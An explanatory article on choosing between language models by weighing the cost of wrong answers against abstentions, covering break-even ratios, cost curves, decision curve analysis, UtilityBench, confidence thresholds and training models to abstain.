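The limit on k can settle the choice between two models. The break-even ratio for GPT-6 Astra and Argon is about 2.1, and k can reach that only if the person is right at least 53% of the time. If the person is right less often, GPT-6 Astra is the better choice however much a mistake costs, because the extra questions Argon abstains on would go to someone whose answers are no better than GPT-6 Astra's guesses.

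People do fall below that level on hard questions. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs reach 65% accuracy on the 198 science questions in another benchmark, GPQA Diamond, while skilled non-experts reach only 34%, even with web access. If AA-Omniscience questions were equally hard for people, k could go up to about 2.9 when an expert took the deferred cases, but only to 1.5 when a non-expert did. An organization with expert reviewers might therefore do better with Argon, while one with non-expert reviewers would do better with GPT-6 Astra. The two benchmarks contain different kinds of questions, so these figures only illustrate how much the reviewer matters.

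h should be measured on the cases that the model passes on, since a person who is right on 95% of all cases may do worse on the ones that are difficult for a model. The formula also assumes that a person's mistake costs the same as a model's. If a second check catches most of the person's mistakes but few of the model's, k can exceed the usual limit of 1/(1 − h). Raising reviewers' accuracy from 80% to 95% also allows a higher k, because it lifts that limit from 5 to 20, and this increases the value of a model that abstains reliably.

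### Choosing among several models

With more than two candidates, a buyer can often rule some out before knowing k. A model's loss per question can also be written as

(1 − accuracy) + (k − 1) × error rate

so a model that is more accurate and also makes fewer errors is better at every k of 1 or more. Such a model dominates the other. The imaginary Model A, for example, dominates Model B despite its higher hallucination rate.

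A model may never be the best choice even if no single rival dominates it. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus didn't dominate Claude 4.5 Haiku, because Haiku made fewer errors. But Opus gave a smaller loss than Haiku up to k = 2.2, and above that, never answering gave a smaller loss than either model. A buyer who wanted as few errors as Haiku made could have sent a random 71% of questions to Opus and left the rest unanswered. Per 100 questions, that would have given about 22 errors and 26 right answers, compared with 16 right answers from Haiku.

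Foster Provost and Tom Fawcett's convex hull method finds such cases systematically. They developed it for systems that sort cases into two classes, but it also works for abstention. The buyer plots each model as a point, with wrong answers on the horizontal axis and right answers on the vertical axis, and plots never answering at zero on both. The buyer then draws the tightest line that passes over all the points and bends only downward. Only models the line touches can be the best choice at any k, so the buyer can discard the rest. The break-even ratio for two neighboring models on the line is the slope between them plus 1.

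Chris Drummond and Robert Holte introduced cost curves, which plot the same information as losses. The horizontal axis is k, the vertical axis is the loss, and each model is a straight line that rises more steeply the more errors the model makes. Two models' lines cross at their break-even ratio, and the model with the lowest line at a given k is the best choice there. Since k has no upper limit, it helps to plot k/(k + 1) instead and to divide the loss by k + 1. Each line then runs from the model's abstention rate at the left edge to its error rate at the right edge.

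Unlike a break-even ratio, a cost curve shows how much a buyer would lose by choosing the wrong model, which is the vertical gap between the lines. A band around each line can also show the uncertainty in the test results. Both methods describe a model only at the operating point where it was tested. If a buyer can adjust how readily the model abstains, each setting has its own line.

The four models with complete results on the newer version of AA-Omniscience make a good example. Their figures come from the leaderboard and Artificial Analysis's October 2026 announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon.

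| k | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| About 1.6 to 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| About 5 to 24 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Above about 24 | Never answering |

Claude Opus 5.5 is missing because its point lies almost exactly on the line between Fable 5.1 and Carbon. At k = 1.6, all three lose about 45 units per 100 questions, and near that ratio Opus 5.5 is at most marginally better than the other two. The higher boundaries are less certain than the first because Argon and Carbon make so few errors that rounding matters more. The switch from Carbon to Argon could come anywhere from about k = 4 to 6.5, and Argon could stop being worthwhile anywhere from k = 21 to 28.

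The best choice also depends on access, since only selected users could get Carbon or Argon at the end of October. A buyer choosing between only the two Claude models would prefer Fable 5.1 at cost ratios up to about 1.6, Opus 5.5 from there to about 4.8, and neither above that. Opus 5.5 would hardly matter to a buyer who could also use the Gemini models.

Newer models will also move the first boundary. Based on Artificial Analysis's November results, GPT-6.2 Astra probably dominates Fable 5.1, with at least equal accuracy and fewer errors.

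A buyer can use such a table without knowing k exactly. Argon has the lowest loss for every k between 8 and 15, so a buyer who knows only that k is in that range can choose Argon. If the buyer knows only that k is between 3 and 8, either Carbon or Argon could be the better choice, but choosing the wrong one would add at most about 8 units of loss per 100 questions.

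## How can the costs of errors and deferrals be estimated?

Few organizations know their k. To work it out, they need to estimate the loss from a wrong answer and the loss from an abstention.

### What goes into each cost

A wrong answer can harm whoever relies on it. The organization may also have to spend time correcting it and may face a legal claim. An abstention takes up the time of the person who answers instead, and the person who asked has to wait. If nobody else answers, the person who asked also loses whatever an answer would have been worth. Costs that arise however the model responds, such as a subscription fee, don't belong in either estimate. An estimate also shouldn't include both a patient's injury and the compensation a clinic pays for it, because compensation only moves the loss from the patient to the clinic.

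Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express these costs in dollars. Their price of error is what an organization would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and they define prices for abstention and delay in the same way. Dividing the price of error by the price of abstention gives k. They suggest that an error might cost $1 in an online shop's search engine and more than $100 in medical note-taking, where each minute of delay might add $1.

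For medical diagnosis they work out the price of error from malpractice claims:

price of error = average payout × chance that an error leads to a claim

They put the payout at $500,000. A doctor faces a claim about once in 13.5 years and makes about 100,000 diagnoses in that time. Two thirds of claims involve a genuine error, so there is one such claim for every 150,000 diagnoses. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, those 150,000 include 1,500 errors. Each error therefore has a 1 in 1,500 chance of leading to a claim and costs $333 on average. (The same passage also gives the estimate as about $1,000, without explaining the difference.)

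This figure covers only the doctor's liability. It assigns no cost to the other 1,499 errors, however ill the patients become. The estimate also falls if doctors make more errors but face the same number of claims. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong, it would drop to $67. It is better to treat $333 as a minimum than as the cost of a misdiagnosis.

### A shop and a clinic

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer questions about its products, such as whether a pan works on an induction stove. One wrong answer in 20 leads to a return that costs the shop $15, and one in 100 loses a customer worth $25 in future profit, so a wrong answer costs $1 on average. When the model abstains, one shopper in five contacts the staff, which costs the shop $1 each time, and 3% give up a purchase that would have earned the shop $20, so an abstention costs 80 cents on average.

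Suppose a clinic uses a model to suggest diagnoses and sends the cases it abstains on to a specialist. Each case takes $15 worth of the specialist's time and makes the patient wait five minutes longer, at $1 a minute. The specialist is wrong 5% of the time, and those mistakes cost as much as the model's. The table shows the results for two costs per error, Zellinger and Thomson's $333 and $10,000, which would be right if one error in 100 did harm worth $1 million.

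| | Shop | Clinic, liability only | Clinic, harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong answer | $1.00 | $333 | $10,000 |
| Staff time per abstention | $0.20 | $15 | $15 |
| Delay per abstention | – | $5 | $5 |
| Lost sales per abstention | $0.60 | – | – |
| Specialist's mistakes per abstention | – | $17 | $500 |
| Total cost of an abstention | $0.80 | $37 | $520 |
| k | 1.25 | 9.1 | 19.2 |

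If the questions were as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, the best of the four models with complete results would be Claude Fable 5.1 for the shop and Gemini 4 Argon for the clinic. The clinic's choice is the same in both columns, even though the cost of an error is thirty times higher in the second, because the specialist's 5% error rate keeps k below 20. If the specialist were right 99% of the time, k would be about 14 in the first column and 83 in the second, and at 83 the clinic should use none of the four.

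Later checks can matter just as much. Suppose the clinic's staff catch nine in ten of the model's wrong suggestions, at a cost of $20 per catch, but accept whatever the specialist tells them. A wrong suggestion would then cost about $1,018 on average instead of $10,000, and k would fall from 19 to 2.

The price of running the model matters much less. Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on difficult math problems, where reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others. Ignoring delay, they found that the reasoning models were worth the extra money once a mistake cost more than 20 cents, though they give the figure as one cent in their abstract. But when they priced delay at $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost about $100 before the slower models were worth using.

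### What a doctor's threshold reveals

Some losses are hard to put in dollars. A doctor may not know the dollar value of a missed cancer but still know how likely cancer must be to justify a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) uses such thresholds to work out how a patient or doctor weighs one harm against another.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold for treatment from the gain P of treating a sick patient and the loss L of treating a healthy one. Treatment is worthwhile if p × P > (1 − p) × L, where p is the chance of illness, so the threshold is L/(L + P). A doctor's choice of threshold therefore implies a ratio of L to P.

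Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) illustrate this with prostate cancer in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*. A blood test identifies men who may have an aggressive tumor, but most of them don't have one, and a biopsy is unpleasant and can cause infection. A urologist might be willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. Nine of those ten biopsies would be unnecessary, so this urologist considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

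The threshold also makes it possible to compare tests. With N patients and a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t/(1 − t)

In a hypothetical group of 100 men, 25 have aggressive cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 with cancer, so using it would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies and miss three cancers. The table gives the net benefit per 100 men.

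| | Cancers found | Unnecessary biopsies | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy every man | 25 | 75 | 16.7 | 6.3 |
| Biopsy if the marker is positive | 22 | 50 | 16.4 | 9.5 |
| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Biopsying everyone is slightly better at a threshold of 10%, the two options are equal at about 11%, and using the marker is better at 20%. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers can find the best option for their own threshold.

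*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model was better than the PCPT model at ranking men with cancer above men without it, scoring 0.67 to PCPT's 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, Sunnybrook's stated probabilities were somewhat off, so it wasn't clear which model doctors should use. The decision curve showed that neither model was better than biopsying every man unless the risk threshold for a biopsy was above 30%, and few men would want to wait for a risk that high.

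The same method works for language models. A right answer takes the place of a true positive, a wrong answer takes the place of a false positive, and Chow's rule gives a threshold of 1 − 1/k. The formula then becomes:

net benefit = accuracy − (k − 1) × error rate

The Omniscience Index is this net benefit at a single threshold, 50%, multiplied by 100.

To find k this way, a manager can ask the staff how many of a model's answers they would look up to catch one wrong one. The largest number they would accept is k. A pharmacist who would look up ten answers, but no more, has a k of 10 and should use an answer unchecked only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. (The urologist's ten biopsies give a ratio of nine because the biopsy that finds the cancer isn't wasted. Looking up an answer takes time whether the answer is right or wrong.)

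A range is easier to agree on than a single number. In an example from the 2016 paper, a urologist has a personal threshold of 10% but can imagine colleagues acting at 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should go below 5%, because roughly 5% of all 70-year-olds have the disease and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might want a threshold of 15%, but few would refuse a biopsy at 20%. The study would therefore plot thresholds from 5% to 20%. The pharmacist could set a range for k in a similar way, by thinking of the most and least cautious colleagues whose practice still seems reasonable.

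A threshold also depends on how much good the action does. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack and the drug prevents one in ten heart attacks, only patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack should take it. If the drug prevents two in ten, the threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, staff should accept fewer look-ups if their reference books are often out of date.

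The main objection is that these numbers are subjective, and people don't always act on the thresholds they give. An anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the risk is low. Vickers and his coauthors reply that a model's probabilities are useless without a threshold to compare them with. That is fair, but it doesn't make a hasty answer reliable. An organization can check its staff's answers against a calculation in money like the clinic's. If the two methods give 10 and 100, at least one has left something out.

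### UtilityBench: a separate cost for each question

Both methods give one k, or one range, for a whole use case. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how harmful an error would be on each of 15,000 questions. Half of the questions have answers and come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, and the right response to those is to abstain.

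Language models judged how harmful a wrong answer to each question would be, using a method called best-worst scaling. Each judge saw four questions at a time and picked the ones where the consequences of an ordinary adult relying on a definite but wrong answer would be worst and mildest. Two judges from different developers assessed each of 18,750 such sets, and further models assessed a set if those two disagreed. A statistical model then turned the choices into a cost, L, for each question. If one question's L is five times another's, the judges' choices imply that an error on it is five times as bad.

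Comparisons like these can't show how bad an error is in absolute terms. Lei and colleagues therefore set the median L at 2, partly because psychologists have found that people feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. L then ranges from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1.

| Response | Utility |
|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −L |
| Abstention on a question with no answer | +1 |
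| Abstention on a question that has an answer | −2 |

The 2 in the last row is the penalty for a refusal. It represents the user's need to find help elsewhere, and it applies even if the model would have been wrong.

If a question has an answer, the model should attempt it when its chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L). Measured against a right answer, a wrong one loses 1 + L and an abstention loses 3, so:

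k = (1 + L)/3

For a question of median severity, k is 1, so the model may as well guess. At the mean L, k is about 2, and for the most dangerous question it is about 35. A legal question about when a piece of evidence is hearsay has an L of 4.77, which makes k 1.9, so a model should answer if its confidence is at least 48%.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and told them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. To compute the overall score, UtilityAUC, they first replaced all of a model's responses with abstentions. They then restored its answers, followed by its own abstentions, and averaged the utility over the whole process. Scores range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash came first, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was much more accurate.

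| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with an answer: right | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Questions with an answer: wrong | about 22% | about 16% |
| Questions with an answer: abstained | about 3% | about 23% |
| Questions with no answer: abstained | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| UtilityAUC | 0.730 | 0.823 |

("About" marks figures calculated from the share of all questions each model answered.) GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below the older GPT-5, which got only 61% of the answerable questions right but abstained on 80% of the unanswerable ones.

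One question describes a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands and asks which of four drugs would be best, without giving a diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol, and Gemini abstained. But Gemini also abstained on the hearsay question, which GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly.

On the answerable questions, the break-even ratio between the two models is about 3. The benchmark's average k is about 2, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably better on that half, and Gemini's lead came from the questions with no answer. If errors in both halves had the average cost, Gemini would have higher average utility when more than about 9% of the questions had no answer. A buyer should therefore estimate what share of its users' questions can't be answered as they stand. It should also estimate the cost of errors, since Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol did better in subjects where that cost was low and Gemini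 did relatively better as it rose.

When allowed to reason for longer, all four models tested got more of the answerable questions right but abstained less on the unanswerable ones, which fits what Kirichenko and colleagues found with older models. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 0.699 to 0.732, that of Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 fell from 0.748 to 0.691, and the other two models' scores hardly changed.

Prompts made a bigger difference. Without the instruction to abstain when unsure, four models answered more than 70% of all questions, and adding it raised their scores by 0.07 to 0.13. Another prompt told the models to consider the consequences of a wrong answer before deciding whether to answer. Compared with no instruction, it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 0.14 and MiMo's by 0.10, but hardly helped Qwen3.7 Plus or GPT-5.6 Luna. A deployer evidently can't rely on models to work out how much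 an error matters, which is another reason to state the penalty in the instructions.

The researchers also ranked responses by confidence on a sample of 3,000 questions. Using the models' stated confidence raised every score by 0.03 to 0.07. In two small models, using the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer also helped, but checking whether five attempts agreed did not.

### How far to trust UtilityBench

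One concern is the use of models as judges. Lei and colleagues asked 25 master's and PhD students to make the same kind of comparisons for 1,500 questions, and the students' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' (1 would be perfect agreement). The agreement also held among questions from the same dataset, so it didn't come only from both groups rating medicine above trivia. But a correlation between rankings shows only that people and models put errors in a similar order. It can't show whether a wrong dose is 5 or 50 times as bad as a wrong date, and k depends on that ratio.

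The penalty for refusing is also the same for every answerable question, whether it is about chest pain or cocktails. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary more. They recalculated the scores with penalties from 0 to 64, and the models' ranking barely changed between 0.5 and 4. Clear changes began at 8 and became substantial from 16 upwards.

That is more reassuring than it may seem for ordinary uses, but less so for dangerous ones. The average k is about 4 at a refusal price of 0.5 and about 1.2 at a price of 4. At a price of 8 it is below 1, which means that a wrong answer is on average better than an abstention, and few buyers would accept that. Even at a refusal price of zero, the average k is only about 6, so it never reaches the clinic's 9 or 19.

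The 20 models also don't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. UtilityBench is more useful to buyers as a method than as a ranking. An organization could give its own experts sets of four questions from its own records, ask them for the best and worst in each, and then estimate the cost of a few errors in dollars to set the scale.

### Choosing when k is uncertain

If an organization can only narrow k to a range, it should check whether that range includes the break-even ratio. The clinic's two estimates, 9.1 and 19.2, are both far above 2.1, the ratio at which GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon do equally well, so the clinic doesn't need a more precise estimate to choose between them. Zellinger and Thomson likewise recommend finding the best model for many possible prices, and note that the same model often remains best over a wide range.

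Suppose instead that a company doesn't know how often its wrong answers lead to serious complaints. It thinks there is an 80% chance that k is 1.2 and a 20% chance that k is 5. The table shows the two models' losses per 100 questions, based on their September results.

| | Loss if k = 1.2 | Loss if k = 5 | Expected loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8 | 112.5 | 55.1 | 32.5 |
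| Gemini 4 Argon | 51.5 | 80.0 | 57.2 | 10.7 |

Expected loss, which weights each outcome by its probability, is slightly lower for GPT-6 Astra. Regret is the extra loss from a choice compared with the best choice for the true k. It could reach 32.5 units for GPT-6 Astra but at most 10.7 for Argon, so a company that wants to minimize its greatest possible regret, as the minimax regret rule prescribes, would choose Argon.

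With two models, the company applies the expected-loss rule by comparing the average k, here 1.96, with the break-even ratio of 2.1. For minimax regret, it compares the midpoint of the range, here 3.1, with the same ratio. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for a doctor who must choose between two treatments and knows a patient's risk only as a range. If every k in the range is equally likely, the average equals the midpoint and the two rules agree.

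(If the cost of an abstention is uncertain too, the company should average the two costs separately and then divide. Suppose an error costs $100 and an abstention is equally likely to cost $5 or $20. The right k is 100 ÷ 12.5, or 8, while averaging the two possible ratios would give 12.5.)

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proposes scores for systems that sort cases into two classes. The scores average regret over only the range of cost ratios that experts consider plausible. The paper's review of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences found that researchers still relied mostly on measures such as accuracy, which treats a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release.

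Expected loss is the better rule if the company has good grounds for its 80% and 20% probabilities. If it made them up, the calculation only looks precise. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider it essential to have rules for people who can't form credible probabilities, and minimax regret is one such rule. It is also attractive here because a wrong estimate of k affects every question in the same direction, while bad luck on single questions evens out over thousands.

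Minimax regret depends too heavily on the ends of the range. If k is between 1 and 3, the rule selects GPT-6 Astra, whose greatest regret is 9.7 units against 13 for Argon. But if k could be as high as 10, GPT-6 Astra's greatest regret rises to about 89 and the choice switches to Argon. To reduce this sensitivity, Dominitz and Manski suggest giving each value of k a weight from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs among the possibilities, then multiplying the regret at that value by the weight. If k = 10 gets a weight of 0.1, the regret there counts as about 9, and GPT-6 Astra remains the choice. The weight is itself a judgment, but using one is better than having to treat a remote possibility as either certain to matter or impossible.

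Putting off the choice because k is uncertain is itself a choice to continue without a model. Vickers and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that doctors should use whichever option looks best now, even if the difference isn't statistically significant, and use the uncertainty to decide whether more research is worthwhile. Knowing k before choosing would cut the company's expected loss from 55.1 to 48.6 units per 100 questions. With an abstention costing $20, that would save $130 per 100 questions. A company with 10,000 questions a year could therefore spend up to $13,000 to find out how often its wrong answers cause serious complaints and still break even within a year.

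### Who should set k when others bear the harm?

An organization that deploys a model pays for every abstention in staff time, but often pays for only a small part of the harm from errors. Suppose a free legal advice service passes abstentions to an adviser, at $20 each, and expects to spend $15 on complaints for each wrong answer. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the service's own k is about 0.7, so a wrong answer costs it less than an abstention and it would choose a model that guesses. But if a wrong answer costs a tenant $1,000 on average, for instance through a missed deadline, counting that loss raises k to about 14, and the service's users would be far better off with a model that abstains.

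Liability narrows this gap only if most victims make a claim. One diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim, according to Zellinger and Thomson's figures. So a deployer's estimate of k should include all the harm from an error, whoever suffers it.

Someone must still decide how much the harm counts. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a long-standing division of labor in economics, in which society decides what counts as welfare and economists work out which policies would achieve it. By the same logic, a deployer's analysts can measure error rates and staff time, but they have no special authority to decide how many delayed patients are as bad as one misdiagnosis.

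Vickers and his coauthors are less strict in the 2016 paper. They say patients should take part in decisions about their own care but needn't help set the range of thresholds for a study, because a wide enough range already covers their different preferences. This works if the person setting the range knows the patients well. The urologist had met many men who dreaded biopsies, but a software company that sells a model to hundreds of clinics doesn't know their patients and has a financial interest in the result.

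Leaving k entirely to the people at risk also has a drawback. If they lose nothing when a model abstains, they may ask for a k so high that no model qualifies. Other users would then wait longer too, since every case passed to a person lengthens the queue. It would be fairer to ask a group of users who don't know whether they will be the one given a wrong answer or one of those kept waiting. The largest number of people they would make wait to spare one person a wrong answer is k.

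## Can the more accurate model be made to abstain when it should?

A leaderboard shows each model at one operating point, the balance of coverage and errors at which the tester ran it. If a model gives a usable confidence score with each answer, its deployer can withhold answers that score below a threshold, and changing the threshold changes the operating point. A buyer could then choose the more accurate model and set the threshold so that it abstains as often as k requires, but only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones well enough.

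### From one operating point to a curve

Suppose an accurate model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 70 right, while a cautious model answers 50 of them and gets 46 right. The accurate model gives each answer a confidence score. The table shows how the accurate model's answers might divide if these scores predict correctness well and if they predict it poorly.

| Accurate model's answers | Informative score | Weak score |
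|---|---|---|
| 50 most confident | 48 right, 2 wrong | 40 right, 10 wrong |
| Next 20 | 14 right, 6 wrong | 14 right, 6 wrong |
| 30 least confident | 8 right, 22 wrong | 16 right, 14 wrong |

If the deployer releases only the 50 most confident answers, both models have the same coverage. With the informative score, the accurate model gets 48 right and 2 wrong, so it scores higher at every k than the cautious model, which gets 46 right and 4 wrong. With the weak score, the accurate model makes 10 errors, so the cautious model is better at that coverage.

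The deployer can also adjust the threshold to suit k. At k = 2, an answer needs a 50% chance of being right, so with the informative score the middle group is worth releasing too. Releasing both groups gives a loss of 46 units, compared with 54 for releasing only the top group and 58 for the cautious model. At k = 5, an answer needs an 80% chance of being right, so the middle group should stay withheld.

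A risk-coverage curve shows all these options by plotting risk, the share of given answers that are wrong (1 minus selective accuracy), against coverage. With the informative score, risk is 4% at 50% coverage, 11% at 70% and 30% at full coverage. With the weak score, risk is 20%, 23% and 30% at the same coverage levels.

The area under this curve, often called AURC, summarizes it, and lower is better. If the order within each group is random, the area is about 0.10 for the informative score and 0.22 for the weak one. An uninformative score would give a flat line at 30% and an area of 0.30.

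The area also shrinks when a model answers more questions correctly. AUROC measures only how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The informative score has an AUROC of 0.87 and the weak one 0.64.

Calibration differs from separation, which is how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If the accurate model gave every answer a confidence of 70% and got 70% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could improve it, because every answer would fall on the same side. A deployer needs separation to get a good curve, and calibration to find the right point on it from k.

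To match Gemini 4 Argon's results on AA-Omniscience at the same coverage, a threshold on Claude Fable 5.1 would have to withhold about 20 of its 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 20 of its 68 right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this requires an AUROC of about 0.9. Some scores in the studies below reach that level, but most don't.

### Where a confidence score can come from

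The simplest method is to tell the model when to abstain. This may change how often it abstains, but it doesn't produce a confidence score. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer to questions in school math, medicine and science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even when the penalty was high enough that they should have answered only if they were 99% confident. However, GPT-5 and Grok 4 did respond to stated penalties in an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, and instructions raised scores on UtilityBench. Because results vary, a deployer has to test whether its own model follows such instructions.

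A model can also state its confidence as a number, and software can apply the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that these numbers were often informative, even though models kept answering when penalties were high. Applying a threshold to the numbers lost much less than letting the models decide whether to answer.

Models often give the same high confidence score to right and wrong answers. In *Beveridge* (2026), which introduces a rival kind of model, five general language models each gave the same maximum score to between 23% and 67% of their answers. Fewer than 95% of each model's top-scored answers were right, and a threshold can't separate answers with equal scores, so no threshold could achieve 95% accuracy. In a legal test reported in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna stated an average confidence of 91% in its wrong choices.

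Other signals come from the model's word probabilities. A deployer can average the probabilities of the words in an answer. Another method, called P(True), is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False". The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that training on human feedback makes these probabilities less well calibrated.

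Agreement among repeated samples is often a better signal. Software sends the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they are spread across the groups, which is called semantic entropy. This multiplies the cost of each question, and it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

The last option is a selector, a separate component trained on marked answers to predict which ones are right. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and so requires access to its weights. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to stop unpromising reasoning partway through. On olympiad math problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right. When the probe stopped 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for other methods of abstaining.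 The gain is large, but answers that are right 64% of the time are worth having only if k is below about 2.8.

### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Once each answer has a score, a deployer might grade a few hundred answers and pick the lowest threshold at which 95% of the released ones are right. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) found that in 147 of 190 evaluations, thresholds chosen this way missed their accuracy target more often than allowed, even though the test cases came from the same source as the graded ones. Searching through many thresholds tends to pick one that did well on the sample partly by luck.

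To guarantee a target accuracy, a deployer needs the model to score above that target in testing. Suppose the deployer fixes the threshold in advance and wants to be 95% sure that at least 95% of released answers are right. That requires 59 marked answers with no mistakes (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%), or 93 with one mistake. For 99% accuracy, it requires 299 with no mistakes. Few pilot tests have that many cases above a high threshold.

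*Selective classification for deep neural networks* (2017), by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, extends this reasoning to a threshold chosen from the data. Brom says the method searches through thresholds and calculates, for each one, the highest true risk compatible with the number of errors observed. It divides the permitted chance of failure among the thresholds it tries, so the guarantee holds for whichever one it selects. Learn then Test, a more recent method, tests each threshold as a hypothesis. Its guarantee held in all 190 evaluations. A less strict rule released more answers on average in 128 of them, but it has no such guarantee.

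Conformal methods can offer a different guarantee, a limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions. With 999 marked questions and a limit of 5%, the deployer picks the lowest threshold that releases at most 49 wrong answers. Even if the answer to the next question is also wrong, that makes 50 errors in 1,000 questions, or 5%. A buyer could easily misread this as a limit on the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If the model answers only 20% of the questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

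All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the marked ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires the marked and future cases to be independent draws from the same population. Conformal methods require only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the marked and future cases together would make no statistical difference. A new group of users, a change in the questions or an update to the model can break either assumption.

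Brom measured how easily that happens with Jev, a commercial model that sorts text into categories. Thresholds set on English requests to guarantee 95% accuracy achieved it in only 8 of 51 other locales. Ordinary typing mistakes also caused guarantees based on clean text to fail. On newly collected items, the methods with safety margins, including Learn then Test, failed in two of six cases. When accuracy was declining over time, resetting the threshold every period worked best, but this requires a steady supply of newly marked cases.

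Even when a guarantee holds, it covers only the average accuracy of the released answers, while Chow's rule applies to each answer. In the example above, the 70 answers ranked highest by the informative score are 89% right, which meets a guarantee of 80%. But the lowest-ranked 20 of those are only 70% right, and at k = 5, releasing them raises the loss from 60 units to 70. A deployer should therefore also check the accuracy of the answers just above the threshold.

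### Training a model to abstain

A developer can instead build the penalty into training. Mohamadi and colleagues propose doing this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. In their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, so k is λ + 1.

They first trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie. Without a penalty, it got about 15% of the test puzzles wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, they report error rates below 2% and abstentions on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

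They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult math problems.

| Penalty in training | k | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 11 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The first step cuts errors by nearly half and lowers accuracy by only one point. The second step gives up much more accuracy for each error it prevents. By the break-even formula, the model trained with a penalty of 10 is better than the one trained with a penalty of 1 only if k is above about 8.

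Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient for a deployer whose k varies. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with the penalty stated in each question. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty rose, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training Qwen3-14B to abstain with filtering its answers. Answers had to have a 65% or 85% chance of being right (k of about 2.9 or 6.7). The training used reinforcement learning to teach the model to answer or abstain. The filtering left the model unchanged, and software released an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was high enough. That estimate came either from P(True), adjusted on 500 marked answers, or from a selector trained on 8,000 marked answers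 to 2,000 questions. The table averages the results for the two thresholds. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open was used to test whether the results carried over to a different dataset.

| | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79% | 43% | 57% | 74% |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 28% | 22% | 10% | 49% |
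| Adjusted P(True) | 20% | 23% | 11% | 64% |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | 10% | 43% |

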